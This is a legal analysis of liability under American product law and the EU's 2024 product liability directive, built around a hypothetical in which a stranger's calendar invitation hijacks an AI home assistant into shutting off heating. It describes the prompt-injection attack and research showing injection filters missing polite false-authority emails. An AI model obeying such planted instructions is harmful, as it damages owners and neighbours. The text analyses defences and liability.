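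## When American law would call the assistant or the device defective

Strict liability covers only products, so the owner of the flooded house may first have to argue that the assistant is a product. A thermostat obviously is, but the platform and the model are software, and American courts have disagreed for decades about whether software counts as a product.

### Is software a product?

The American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability, published in 1998, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Electricity and some other things can qualify if they are distributed and used in much the same way.

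Early disputes concerned information rather than programs. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the encyclopedia from aviation charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. That remark was not binding because the case did not involve software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and nearby states, held that a program that scored defendants' risk before trial was not a product, because nobody distributed it commercially and it was neither tangible nor similar to a tangible thing.

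The most influential ruling on AI so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had spent months talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI before he died by suicide. The app's maker argued that the app was a service rather than a product. Judge Anne Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas and words as products, which left little room for a product claim over what the chatbots wrote. But Garcia had also complained about design choices, such as the lack of age checks and the human mannerisms that the developers gave the chatbots. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself. She drew on a Florida trial court's ruling in a case where a Lyft driver hit someone and the victim blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver.

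Lawyers have read the ruling differently. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a change in the law, while Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* treats whether software is a product as an open question. Conway answered that question, but only for claims about design, and as a single trial judge who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

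Later cases have not settled the question. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, groups *Garcia* with the federal litigation over social media addiction, where another judge examined the platforms feature by feature instead of accepting that they were simply services. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a California case in which the court was unwilling to extend product liability to such features, but a jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. The verdict suggests that plaintiffs who lose the argument over products can still win in negligence.

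OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT is a product. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits in February 2026 as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", and OpenAI's filings there describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service" (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In October the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, partly on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Their main complaint is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, which does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. By December 2026 no appeals court appeared to have decided whether a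 language model is a product.

The owner of the flooded house has a better argument than Garcia did. In the chatbot cases, the harm came through what a person read and felt. Here the owner is complaining about what the software did, and nobody read the command that switched off the heating. That makes the assistant much more like an aviation chart than an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It also weakens any defence based on free speech. Conway was not prepared to treat a chatbot's conversation as protected speech at that stage of the case, and a command to a boiler has a weaker claim to that protection.

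The companies might also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content, because a stranger wrote the invitation. But an owner who sues over the missing confirmation step is challenging the platform's own design, not the calendar's display of the invitation.

Strict liability applies only to commercial sellers and distributors, which could protect the volunteers behind Home Assistant and perhaps the foundation too. The neighbour does not need to have bought any of the products to bring a claim. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, and every other state that had faced the question by then had done the same.

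### Three kinds of defect and two tests

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so it affects every unit. A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a danger.

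Like the stolen Kias, the thermostat had no manufacturing defect, because the company built it as intended. The model is less straightforward, because its provider intended it to put the owner's words first, and on that day it didn't. But every customer uses the same trained model with the same weakness, so courts would probably treat the weakness as a matter of design.

Courts sometimes let a plaintiff prove a defect without explaining the technical fault. Under section 3 of the Restatement, a jury may infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens because of one, and other causes do not fully account for it. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. An assistant that shuts down the heating when asked about next week's appointments looks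 similar. The companies would answer that a criminal had sent instructions to the assistant, while nobody had interfered with the car.

States use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. The Restatement's version also requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

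Where the owner lives may therefore decide the case. Statutes in Ohio and Texas generally require the plaintiff to show a feasible alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2015 to impose that requirement and kept the consumer-expectations test. California lets a plaintiff use either that test or a risk-benefit test, under which the company must prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

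The consumer-expectations test would probably favor the owner if the court allowed it, because hardly anybody who buys a smart thermostat expects it to obey a stranger's meeting invitation. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the test to products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. The companies would call experts to testify that people have no settled expectations about how language models handle planted text. A jury might well reject that argument, but a judge could decide that the jury may not use the test at all, so a careful lawyer would also prepare an alternative design for each of the three products.

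### The thermostat

The alternative design for the thermostat is a built-in minimum temperature, below which the heating comes on regardless of any command. Google's Nest thermostats already have something close to this, called "safety temperatures". Below the lower one, the heating starts even if the owner has switched the system off. The fact that a large competitor already sells such a feature is strong evidence that the design is feasible.

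A minimum temperature also protects against a stolen password, a child with a phone, or a bug, so it would not help the maker to argue that its engineers had never heard of hijacked assistants. In January 2016 a faulty software update drained the batteries of Nest thermostats and left some owners without heat. Any maker that designed a thermostat after that had reason to plan for a remote failure. The incident also shows why the protection should be in hardware, separate from the main software, since a thermostat with a dead battery can't enforce a minimum.

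A minimum temperature also has to be high enough to have saved the pipes. The American Red Cross advises people who travel in cold weather to leave the heating at 55°F (13°C) or above. If the thermostat hangs in a warm hallway and the pipe runs through an outside wall, a minimum of 40°F (4°C) might not have prevented the burst. The owner would need an engineer to work out how cold the inside of the wall would have been. An adjustable minimum helps only if the assistant has no permission to lower it.

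The drawbacks are small. Some owners want to turn the heating off completely, for example after draining the pipes of a holiday home, but they could do that with a switch on the device. Under the risk-utility test, the claim against the thermostat maker is the strongest of the three.

### The platform

The platform could have asked the owner to confirm before it shut down the heating. In a June 2026 analysis of AI agents, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to argue that an agent is defective if it doesn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers would have their agents check proposed actions against constraints and keep logs that a court could examine. No court has adopted the standard, but the logs would help an owner trace the command back to the invitation.

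Confirmation has known weaknesses. People who receive many requests for approval stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded users will approve unsafe actions, and the notification attack on Gemini bypassed the confirmation step. A platform can avoid most of these problems by reserving confirmation for a handful of dangerous commands, such as switching off the heating in freezing weather, and having conventional software display the exact action on the owner's phone, outside the conversation with the assistant. An owner would see such a request perhaps once or twice a winter.

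The second alternative is to keep untrusted content away from the device controls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google, base six designs on the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In the simplest design that would help here, the assistant decides which steps to take before it reads anything from outside. If a user asked about the coming week, it would plan to open the calendar and write a summary. An invitation could then corrupt the summary, but it couldn't add a step that operated the boiler.

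A stricter design uses one model that controls the tools and never sees untrusted text, and a second that reads the text but has no tools. If the owner wants the heating to drop during trips, the second model could read the calendar and report only yes or no on whether the owner is away. Planted text might produce a false yes, but the house would cool only to the temperature the owner had chosen for trips, and the boiler would stay on.

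The separation has to last for the whole conversation. A plaintiff could argue that Google's division of Gemini into components is an incomplete version of this design, because the planted text still reached the central model.

All this makes the assistant somewhat less useful, because it can no longer act freely on what it reads. If a plumber emails to ask for the heating to be off on Tuesday, the owner must give the command personally. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) object in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that a system which cuts off outside content will also ignore genuine approvals and requests. That drawback is serious for an office assistant that handles hundreds of emails a day but minor for one that controls a boiler.

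A platform that is separate from the assistant can reasonably argue that it receives a command, may have no information about what the model read beforehand, and so cannot separate anything by itself. It could refuse to connect assistants that lack such a separation, but a jury may find the confirmation step easier to understand and to demand.

Companies often add protections after an attack, as Google did with confirmations. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the owner generally can't use an improvement made after the flood to prove that the earlier design was defective, but can use it to prove that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that. California's state courts are more permissive and have admitted such evidence in strict liability cases since 1974.

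### The model

The obvious alternative for the model itself is better training. Providers already train models to resist planted instructions, so the owner would have to show that a reasonable provider could have trained the model better, and that this would have kept it from following the instructions in the invitation.

The published numbers are hard to use in court. In their September 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 30 agents and 1,054 test cases in which an agent built on GPT-4 followed planted instructions about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date. They also warn against directly comparing results for different kinds of defence, because the defences intervene at different points.

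Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments show how much a test result depends on the attacker. Fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against an email assistant, but the rate rose to 96.7% when an automated attacker kept revising the circumstances it claimed. A jury could hear the first figure from the provider, truthfully, and then the second from the owner's expert.

They also tested two filters made to detect planted instructions, using emails that made false claims of authority but had none of the wording typical of an attack. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So a filter that catches crude attacks may miss a polite email that claims the owner has already agreed.

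Training had mixed effects. The researchers compared an open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, with a version trained to resist injection. Neither version sent an email in response to a large set of ordinary planted instructions. But when the user had asked only for a summary, the trained version still sent unrequested replies in 85% to 88% of cases, compared with 50% to 54% for the original. It was also worse at reporting attacks when told to look for them, flagging 55% compared with the original's 90%. These results cover only emails and one older model, so they are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would switch off a boiler. But they make it harder to argue that a provider was unreasonable not to train its model this way.

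A modest improvement in training may not help the owner's case either. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack succeeds 20% of the time and better training would have cut that to 10%. The training would have stopped only half of the successful attacks, but the owner has to prove a more than 50% chance that it would have prevented this flood. The owner's lawyer would have a stronger argument if a rival's model reliably refuses the same invitation.

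National Law Review raised a further difficulty about the ChatGPT cases. With ordinary software, an expert can point to the line of code that caused the harm and rewrite it, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has acknowledged that developers don't know precisely why a model makes the choices it does. The owner can avoid this problem by proposing a change to the software around the model, such as a confirmation step, though that moves the claim towards the platform.

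### If nobody can fix the flaw

A model provider could therefore use the security research as a defence. Schneier sees no way to block prompt injection as a class. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that any fixed policy will either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests, because an attacker can always supply a false story that would justify the action if it were true. The provider would argue that, under the Restatement, there is no defect if no reasonable alternative exists.

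An older version of the Restatement exempts from strict liability products that nobody can make safe but that are worth having anyway, such as the rabies vaccine. Courts have mostly confined the exemption to drugs and medical products, and voice-controlled heating is much less valuable than a rabies vaccine. Still, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

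The owner can reply that the product was defective because it was sold to control a house despite a flaw that nobody could remove. Some precedent supports calling a product defective even when no safer design exists. In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), a man dived into an above-ground swimming pool and his hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom. New Jersey's Supreme Court let a jury consider whether the pool's risks outweighed its usefulness, even if no safer lining existed. The state's legislature narrowed that rule four years later, and the Restatement keeps only a narrow exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, with the exploding cigar as its example. An assistant that lets a disabled person control the heating from bed has a clear use, so it would be hard to fit within that exception.

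The reply works better if it proposes a narrower change. The alternative design could be the same assistant, still able to lower the heating but unable to switch it off in freezing weather without asking. This removes almost nothing that owners use, so it avoids companies' usual objection that a product without its main function is a different product. That objection would be fair if the design removed the heating controls altogether. By 2024, Google had kept Gemini from performing some actions on locks and garage doors, and people went on using the assistant.

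The impossibility argument is also much weaker when applied to a rule about one command to one boiler. The argument concerns a policy that has to deal with every kind of request, whereas this rule will block very few legitimate requests, and the owner can override it with a tap. The defence may well protect a company that sells a general model, but it shouldn't protect the company that decided which commands that model could send to a house.

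### Would a warning be enough?

A warning costs less than a redesign. A company might tell customers that messages from strangers can influence the assistant and advise them not to rely on it for heating. Google's notice that home controls are "for convenience only" partly does this.

Under the Restatement, a warning doesn't generally excuse a company that could reasonably have adopted a safer design, because people forget warnings or never read them. Some states still give weight to an older comment, under which a seller who gives a warning may assume that customers will follow it. It is also unclear how an owner could follow this company's warning, because the only complete precaution would be to disconnect the assistant either from the email and calendar or from the heating, and the company had advertised using them together. The neighbour would never have seen the warning.

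An owner who sues over a missing warning may have trouble showing that it caused the damage. Conway explained in *Garcia* that a plaintiff in Florida usually can't blame the harm on an inadequate warning if they didn't read the warnings that came with the product or already knew the risk. This could hurt the many people who accept a software company's terms without reading them. Someone who connected an assistant to the boiler after reading about the Tel Aviv apartment might also lose the claim, because they already knew the risk. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. An owner could similarly allege that they wouldn't have connected the heating if they had seen a clear warning during installation.

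### The supplier of a part

In the invented case, the model provider supplied a part but sold neither the platform nor the thermostat. Under section 5 of the Restatement, the supplier of a part is liable only if one of two things is true. Either the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm, or the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and that defect caused the harm. The rule protects a company that makes a sound, general-purpose part and can't supervise everything its customers build with it.

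The closest precedent is again *Garcia*, because Garcia also sued Google. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and supplied cloud computing that the app could not have existed without. Conway held that merely using technology similar to a model Google had described publicly wouldn't be enough, but that the alleged contributions and specialised computing services together were enough for the claim to go ahead. Conway contrasted them with an earlier case in which a supplier had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn but had not participated substantially in integrating them into the car.

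Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and denied creating, designing or managing the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, points out that the court could not yet consider evidence of what Google had done about the risks its employees had raised. The case settled before anyone tested the allegations. The court also treated computing power as part of the integration. A later court could easily reject that, since a supplier of electricity is just as necessary.

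A provider that sells access to a general model on standard terms has a good chance of avoiding the second situation, because it doesn't know whether a customer is building a tutor or a boiler control. Its position changes if its engineers help the platform connect the model to heating systems, or if it trains the model on smart-home commands for that customer and approves the result. Google would have trouble using the rule at all in the Tel Aviv apartment case, because it made all of the finished system except the devices.

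The first situation raises a harder question: whether a model that can't reliably tell its owner's words from a stranger's is defective in itself. This weakness does little damage in a program that only writes poems, but it becomes dangerous when someone connects the model to a boiler. The provider would therefore blame the integration and say that the platform knew about the weakness as well as anyone. But providers now train and advertise their models specifically for using tools and acting on email. A model sold for that purpose fails at its advertised job when it follows planted instructions, so the provider would have a much weaker argument that the component itself wasn't defective.

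An owner who runs an open model at home through Ollama and connects it to Home Assistant has done the integration themselves. The provider did supply the actual model, unlike in the hypothetical that Conway dismissed, but it had no contact with the owner and couldn't withdraw or update the copy. That leaves only the first situation, and the company being sued may have given the model away for free.

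### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle whether an AI model is a product. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers for defective design and inadequate warnings. It would also stop developers from using their terms of service to make customers give up those rights, and states could keep stronger protections. Under the Act, the owner of the flooded house would not have to argue that the model is a product but would still have to prove a defect.

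Interest in liability grew after the Hugging Face attack. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that in September 2026 senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability for the models' misuse. The senators argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Extending liability to users could affect homeowners. An owner hasn't misused an assistant that a stranger hijacked, but a loosely written law might leave room to argue otherwise.

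Other proposals would reduce liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI, but it wouldn't cover a system sold to a homeowner. Efforts to override state AI laws could have a much wider effect. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. That December President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft legislation to replace them with a national framework. An executive order cannot itself abolish a state's product liability law.

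Axios reported in August 2026 that federal legislation was moving slowly, and described a law against publishing nonconsensual intimate images as the main AI-specific statute Congress had enacted. Meanwhile, states are adding laws that a federal law might override. A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

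If Congress overrides state law, the owner's claim could depend on how the statute is worded. The House's 2025 text covered any state "law or regulation". In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that similar words in a boating statute did not block ordinary injury claims under judge-made law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices did block them. A federal AI statute that used the word "requirements" could end the owner's product liability claim without replacing it.

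## Europe's strict liability for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, defines software as a product, so the owner of the flooded house wouldn't have to argue over whether an assistant is one. Each member state has to write the directive into national law, and a German owner would sue under the German version. States may not give victims more or less protection than the directive does, except on a few points it leaves open.

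The articles of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) contain the rules, and the recitals before them explain what the legislators meant. Recitals don't bind a court, but judges use them to interpret unclear articles, and several of this directive's recitals describe something very close to a hijacked assistant.

To apply the directive to the hypothetical case, suppose the house is in Germany, the three companies first supplied their products there in early 2028, and the pipes burst in January 2029.

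### Most homes stay under the 1985 rules

The later date is necessary because the directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", while the 1985 rules were to continue for products from before that date, so neither would have covered a thermostat launched on 9 December. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

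Placing on the market means first supplying a product in the EU in the course of business, and EU product law generally applies this test to each unit separately. If a thermostat reached a wholesaler in November 2026, the old rules govern it even if a homeowner buys it the next summer. Nearly every connected device now in a European home is therefore under the 1985 rules and will remain so. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under those rules. The rules also excluded the first €500 of property damage, a deduction that the new directive drops (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

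Software is harder to date, because a company may launch an assistant once and then change it for years. Under the recitals, a substantial modification counts as a new launch even if the company makes it through an update. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) goes a little further and warns that any "substantial modification or update" may bring an older product under the new rules. A routine security patch shouldn't be enough, because unless product safety law sets its own threshold, the change must add to the danger and alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. An update that lets a chat assistant from 2025 control boilers for the first time would probably qualify.

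Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive, and some will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and seven that had taken first steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would apply only from 1 January 2027, as Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

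A delay matters to victims because one private party generally can't enforce a directive against another until the state has turned it into national law. Until then, an Austrian owner would depend on the country's 1988 act, which courts must read in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. The owner might also have a claim against the state for being late.

### The model, the platform and the thermostat

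Recital 13 covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service. It treats the developer of that software as a manufacturer, and this includes the platform's developer. In Europe, OpenAI therefore could not rely on its argument that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

The model provider has slightly more room to argue that it doesn't supply a product. The recital mentions AI *systems*, and the EU's AI Act treats a model as part of a system rather than a system in itself. Information isn't a product either, so a provider could compare a trained model to an e-book. But the recital explains that software matters because it can cause damage "through its execution", and a model that issues commands to a boiler fits that description much better than a book does. The directive also covers components, which can be intangible, so even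 if the model isn't a product in its own right, it is still a component of the assistant.

The directive also covers some digital services. A "related service" is one that a product needs to perform one of its functions, and the European Union lists a voice assistant that controls other products as an example. Such a service counts as a component of a thermostat if it is within the thermostat maker's control.

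For this purpose, a manufacturer "controls" a component if it connects or supplies the component itself, or authorises or consents to somebody else doing so. Making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a connection doesn't by itself count as consent. So if a thermostat just has an open interface that the platform uses, the assistant remains somebody else's product. If the thermostat's maker presents the assistant as part of the thermostat, the maker is liable for damage caused by defects in either. A "works with" logo could count as recommending a brand or as presenting the assistant as part of the product, and courts will have to decide which.

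### Open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Contributing code does not count as supplying a product, and under the recitals, non-profit organisations that give such software away are presumed not to be acting commercially. This protects the volunteers behind Home Assistant and, at least for the free download, very probably the foundation. The protection ends if the supplier charges for the software, or supplies it in exchange for personal data that it uses for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

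A company that builds free software into its products takes on liability that the software's developers don't have. If a firm sells a smart-home hub with Home Assistant installed, the owner can sue that firm over a flaw in the volunteers' code. Januschewsky expects the same liability to apply to anyone who copies an open-source project, rebuilds it and sells the result. A local electrician who assembles a system from free software components and sells it as a package could also count as a manufacturer.

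The exemption may not cover open models from large companies. Supplying something free of charge can still be a commercial activity, and a company may well give a model away to attract customers for its other services. A model also may not count as open-source software if the company releases the trained weights but not the training data, or restricts their use by licence. Januschewsky tentatively thinks that a free tool on a business's own website falls outside the exemption, because the business context matters more than the fact that the tool is free. That seems the better reading, but it remains untested.

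An owner who linked Home Assistant, OpenClaw and an open model without paying anyone may be able to sue only the thermostat maker under the directive. That maker probably never consented to the combination, so the owner would have to show that the thermostat itself was defective.

### Which losses count

The owner can claim for damage to property, including pipes, floors and ceilings, because nothing in the definition excludes buildings. The cost of a hotel during the repairs would also qualify, since the directive covers material losses resulting from the damage. National law determines how courts calculate compensation. The owner can't claim for the thermostat itself, because the directive always excludes the defective product. A boiler that froze would be covered if the owner had bought the thermostat separately, but not if the boiler's manufacturer had built it in.

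The argument that succeeded in Florida, that the whole house is the product, would fail in Europe, where a house isn't a product because it isn't movable.

The directive does not cover purely financial loss. If the attacker had run the boiler for a week in an empty house, the owner could not use the directive to recover the fuel bill. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable for injuries even without fault, but not for money the agent loses.

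Only natural persons can claim, and only for property that they don't use exclusively for work. The neighbour recovers the $20,000 if they own the flat downstairs and live there. A company that owned the flat would have no claim under the directive, and a dentist who rented rooms below would have no claim for the treatment chairs. The directive covers a laptop that someone uses for both work and games, but not the loss of data that they use even partly for work.

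The owner's insurer can also claim under the directive, because Article 5 allows claims by a party that has taken over the victim's rights through subrogation.

### When the assistant is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that EU or national law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the judge asks what the public is entitled to expect, regardless of what the owner believed. The owner doesn't have to propose an alternative design, although a good one would help show what people may reasonably expect.

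Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 fit the invented case unusually well. One is the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to connect, and the recitals give a smart home as the example. By 2028 a thermostat maker can hardly claim that it didn't foresee a connection to an AI assistant. A rival thermostat's minimum temperature is useful evidence, but the owner will need more, because the existence of a better product does not by itself make another defective.

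The directive also favours the owner on timing. The Sixth Circuit looked at what Kia and Hyundai should have known when they built their cars. Under the directive, a product remains within its manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still send updates, and the court can consider the safety people were entitled to expect up to the moment that control ended. If a thermostat was designed before language models were a concern, its maker has a weaker defence based on the product's age if it could have added a minimum temperature through an update.

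Under Recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that home controls are "for convenience only" would not protect a company whose platform was unsafely designed.

Recital 32 is the most threatening passage for the model provider. Under it, a company that builds something that can "develop unexpected behaviour" is responsible for any harm that results. The provider would argue that the public isn't entitled to expect a model that never follows planted instructions, because nobody can build one. A court might accept this for a general model that people use to draft letters. The argument is much less persuasive for a complete assistant with access to the heating, because people may well be entitled to expect a check between the assistant and the heating. Unlike the older American Restatement, the directive has no exemption for known dangers that nobody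 can remove.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act raises the standard

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of hardware and software, will raise the legally required level of safety. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). A demonstration by researchers, like the one in Tel Aviv, would not trigger this duty. But if criminals had used the same trick on other homes in December, the platform's report would show the date it learned of the attacks.

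The Act's design requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027. Among other things, manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The Act classes smart-home virtual assistants and smart door locks as important products, which must undergo stricter checks.

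Under Article 7 of the directive, a court must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when it decides whether a product is defective. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the owner shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement, provided that the requirement was meant to protect against the risk of the damage that occurred. The companies will certainly contest that condition. They can argue that cybersecurity rules are meant to protect data and networks, not physical property. The owner can reply that a rule against letting strangers control a heating system is partly meant to prevent the damage they could do with it. The owner's argument looks stronger, especially since a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective under recital 32, but no court has ruled on the question.

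The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to prompt injection. The industry knows about it, researchers have exploited it repeatedly, and no provider can remove it from a model. Read literally, the ban would keep every AI assistant with this vulnerability off the market. Manufacturers will point out that the Act ties its requirements to a risk assessment for each product. An assistant whose dangerous commands pass through a conventional check would be easier to defend than one that sends them straight to the boiler.

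The Act also requires products to record security-related activity. A pipe frozen by a hijacked assistant looks like any other frozen pipe, but the logging requirement could solve this problem, because recital 46 of the liability directive extends the presumption of a defect to products that lack the logging the law requires. A product launched in spring 2027 would fall under the new liability rules but not yet under the Act's design requirements, so its buyer would have neither presumption.

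### Whom the owner can sue

The owner can sue the manufacturer of any defective product in the chain. If the platform built a defective model into its assistant, the owner can sue both the platform and the model provider. The directive makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, so the owner can claim full compensation from any one of them. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product counts as its manufacturer, so an energy supplier that sells a thermostat and assistant under its own logo could not avoid a claim by referring the owner to the firm that wrote the software.

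The model provider has one defence that resembles the American rule on component suppliers. It is not liable if it proves that the finished product was defective because of that product's design or because of instructions from the company that designed it. This defence could work well for a provider that had told the platform to require confirmation before dangerous commands. It is weaker if the provider advertised the model for controlling devices.

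American insurers spent two years disputing whether a California court had jurisdiction over the Korean carmakers. A European owner can often avoid such a dispute because, if the thermostat's maker is outside the EU, its importer and any authorised representative are also liable. If neither exists in the EU, the fulfilment service provider is liable. This is a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. A shop becomes liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the owner's request.

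The same one-month rule applies to an "online platform", which in the directive means a marketplace where consumers buy from traders, not the software that connects an assistant to a boiler. A marketplace can be liable only if an average consumer would think that it, or a trader under its authority, was selling the thermostat.

These rules work best for physical goods. Someone has to import a foreign thermostat into the EU, whereas a German user can download an assistant directly from an American company without an importer. The AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, with an exception for some open models. That representative might also be liable, because the recitals to the liability directive refer to representatives appointed for specified tasks under EU law, but nobody has tested this.

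### Getting the logs, and what the court may presume

In principle, the owner still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the companies have most of the evidence. Under Article 9, once the owner has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Here that would include the platform's command logs and the provider's tests of how often its model follows planted instructions. The companies can ask for the owner's evidence in return, such as the calendar and the assistant's history.

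Under the recitals, disclosure can include documents that a company has to create by compiling what it has. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues found in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated August 2026) that states differ on this. Denmark's draft expressly allows orders to create such documents, while Finland's limits them to how a party presents existing evidence.

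If a company refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes. The owner would argue that the assistant's malfunction was just as obvious, and the companies would answer that a stranger's message caused the assistant's behavior.

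Once the owner has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Judges should decide this mainly from similar cases. No published cases involve hijacked assistants, but pipes typically freeze when heating goes off in a hard frost, so the presumption should readily apply against the thermostat maker.

The last presumption helps most against the model provider. It applies if, even after disclosure, the owner faces excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link because the matter is technically complex. The owner then need only show that the defect, or the link, is likely. Recital 48 names machine learning as an example of complexity and does not require the victim to explain how the AI system works. The lower standard of proof matters a great deal in Germany, where a judge must ordinarily be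 fully convinced of a fact rather than find it more likely than not. Finland and Sweden proposed wording that could make the presumption easier to obtain, but Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits that.

All these presumptions are rebuttable, and the owner must still show that a defect was the "likely" cause of the flood. That would be hard to show for poor training if better training would have stopped only half of the successful attacks. The case against the platform is simpler, because a confirmation request on the owner's phone would have stopped the command unless the owner approved it.

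### Exemptions and missing updates

Manufacturers have traditionally been able to escape liability by proving that a defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. For connected products, that exemption no longer applies if the defect comes from software, a related service, a substantial modification or a lack of necessary safety updates, and the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A platform that introduced the weakness through an update in November 2028 is as liable as if it had sold the product with it.

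The directive makes a manufacturer liable for damage if a missing update left the product unsafe. If the manufacturer supplied the update but the owner never installed it, the manufacturer is not responsible for its absence. The directive doesn't itself require anyone to provide updates, although the Cyber Resilience Act does.

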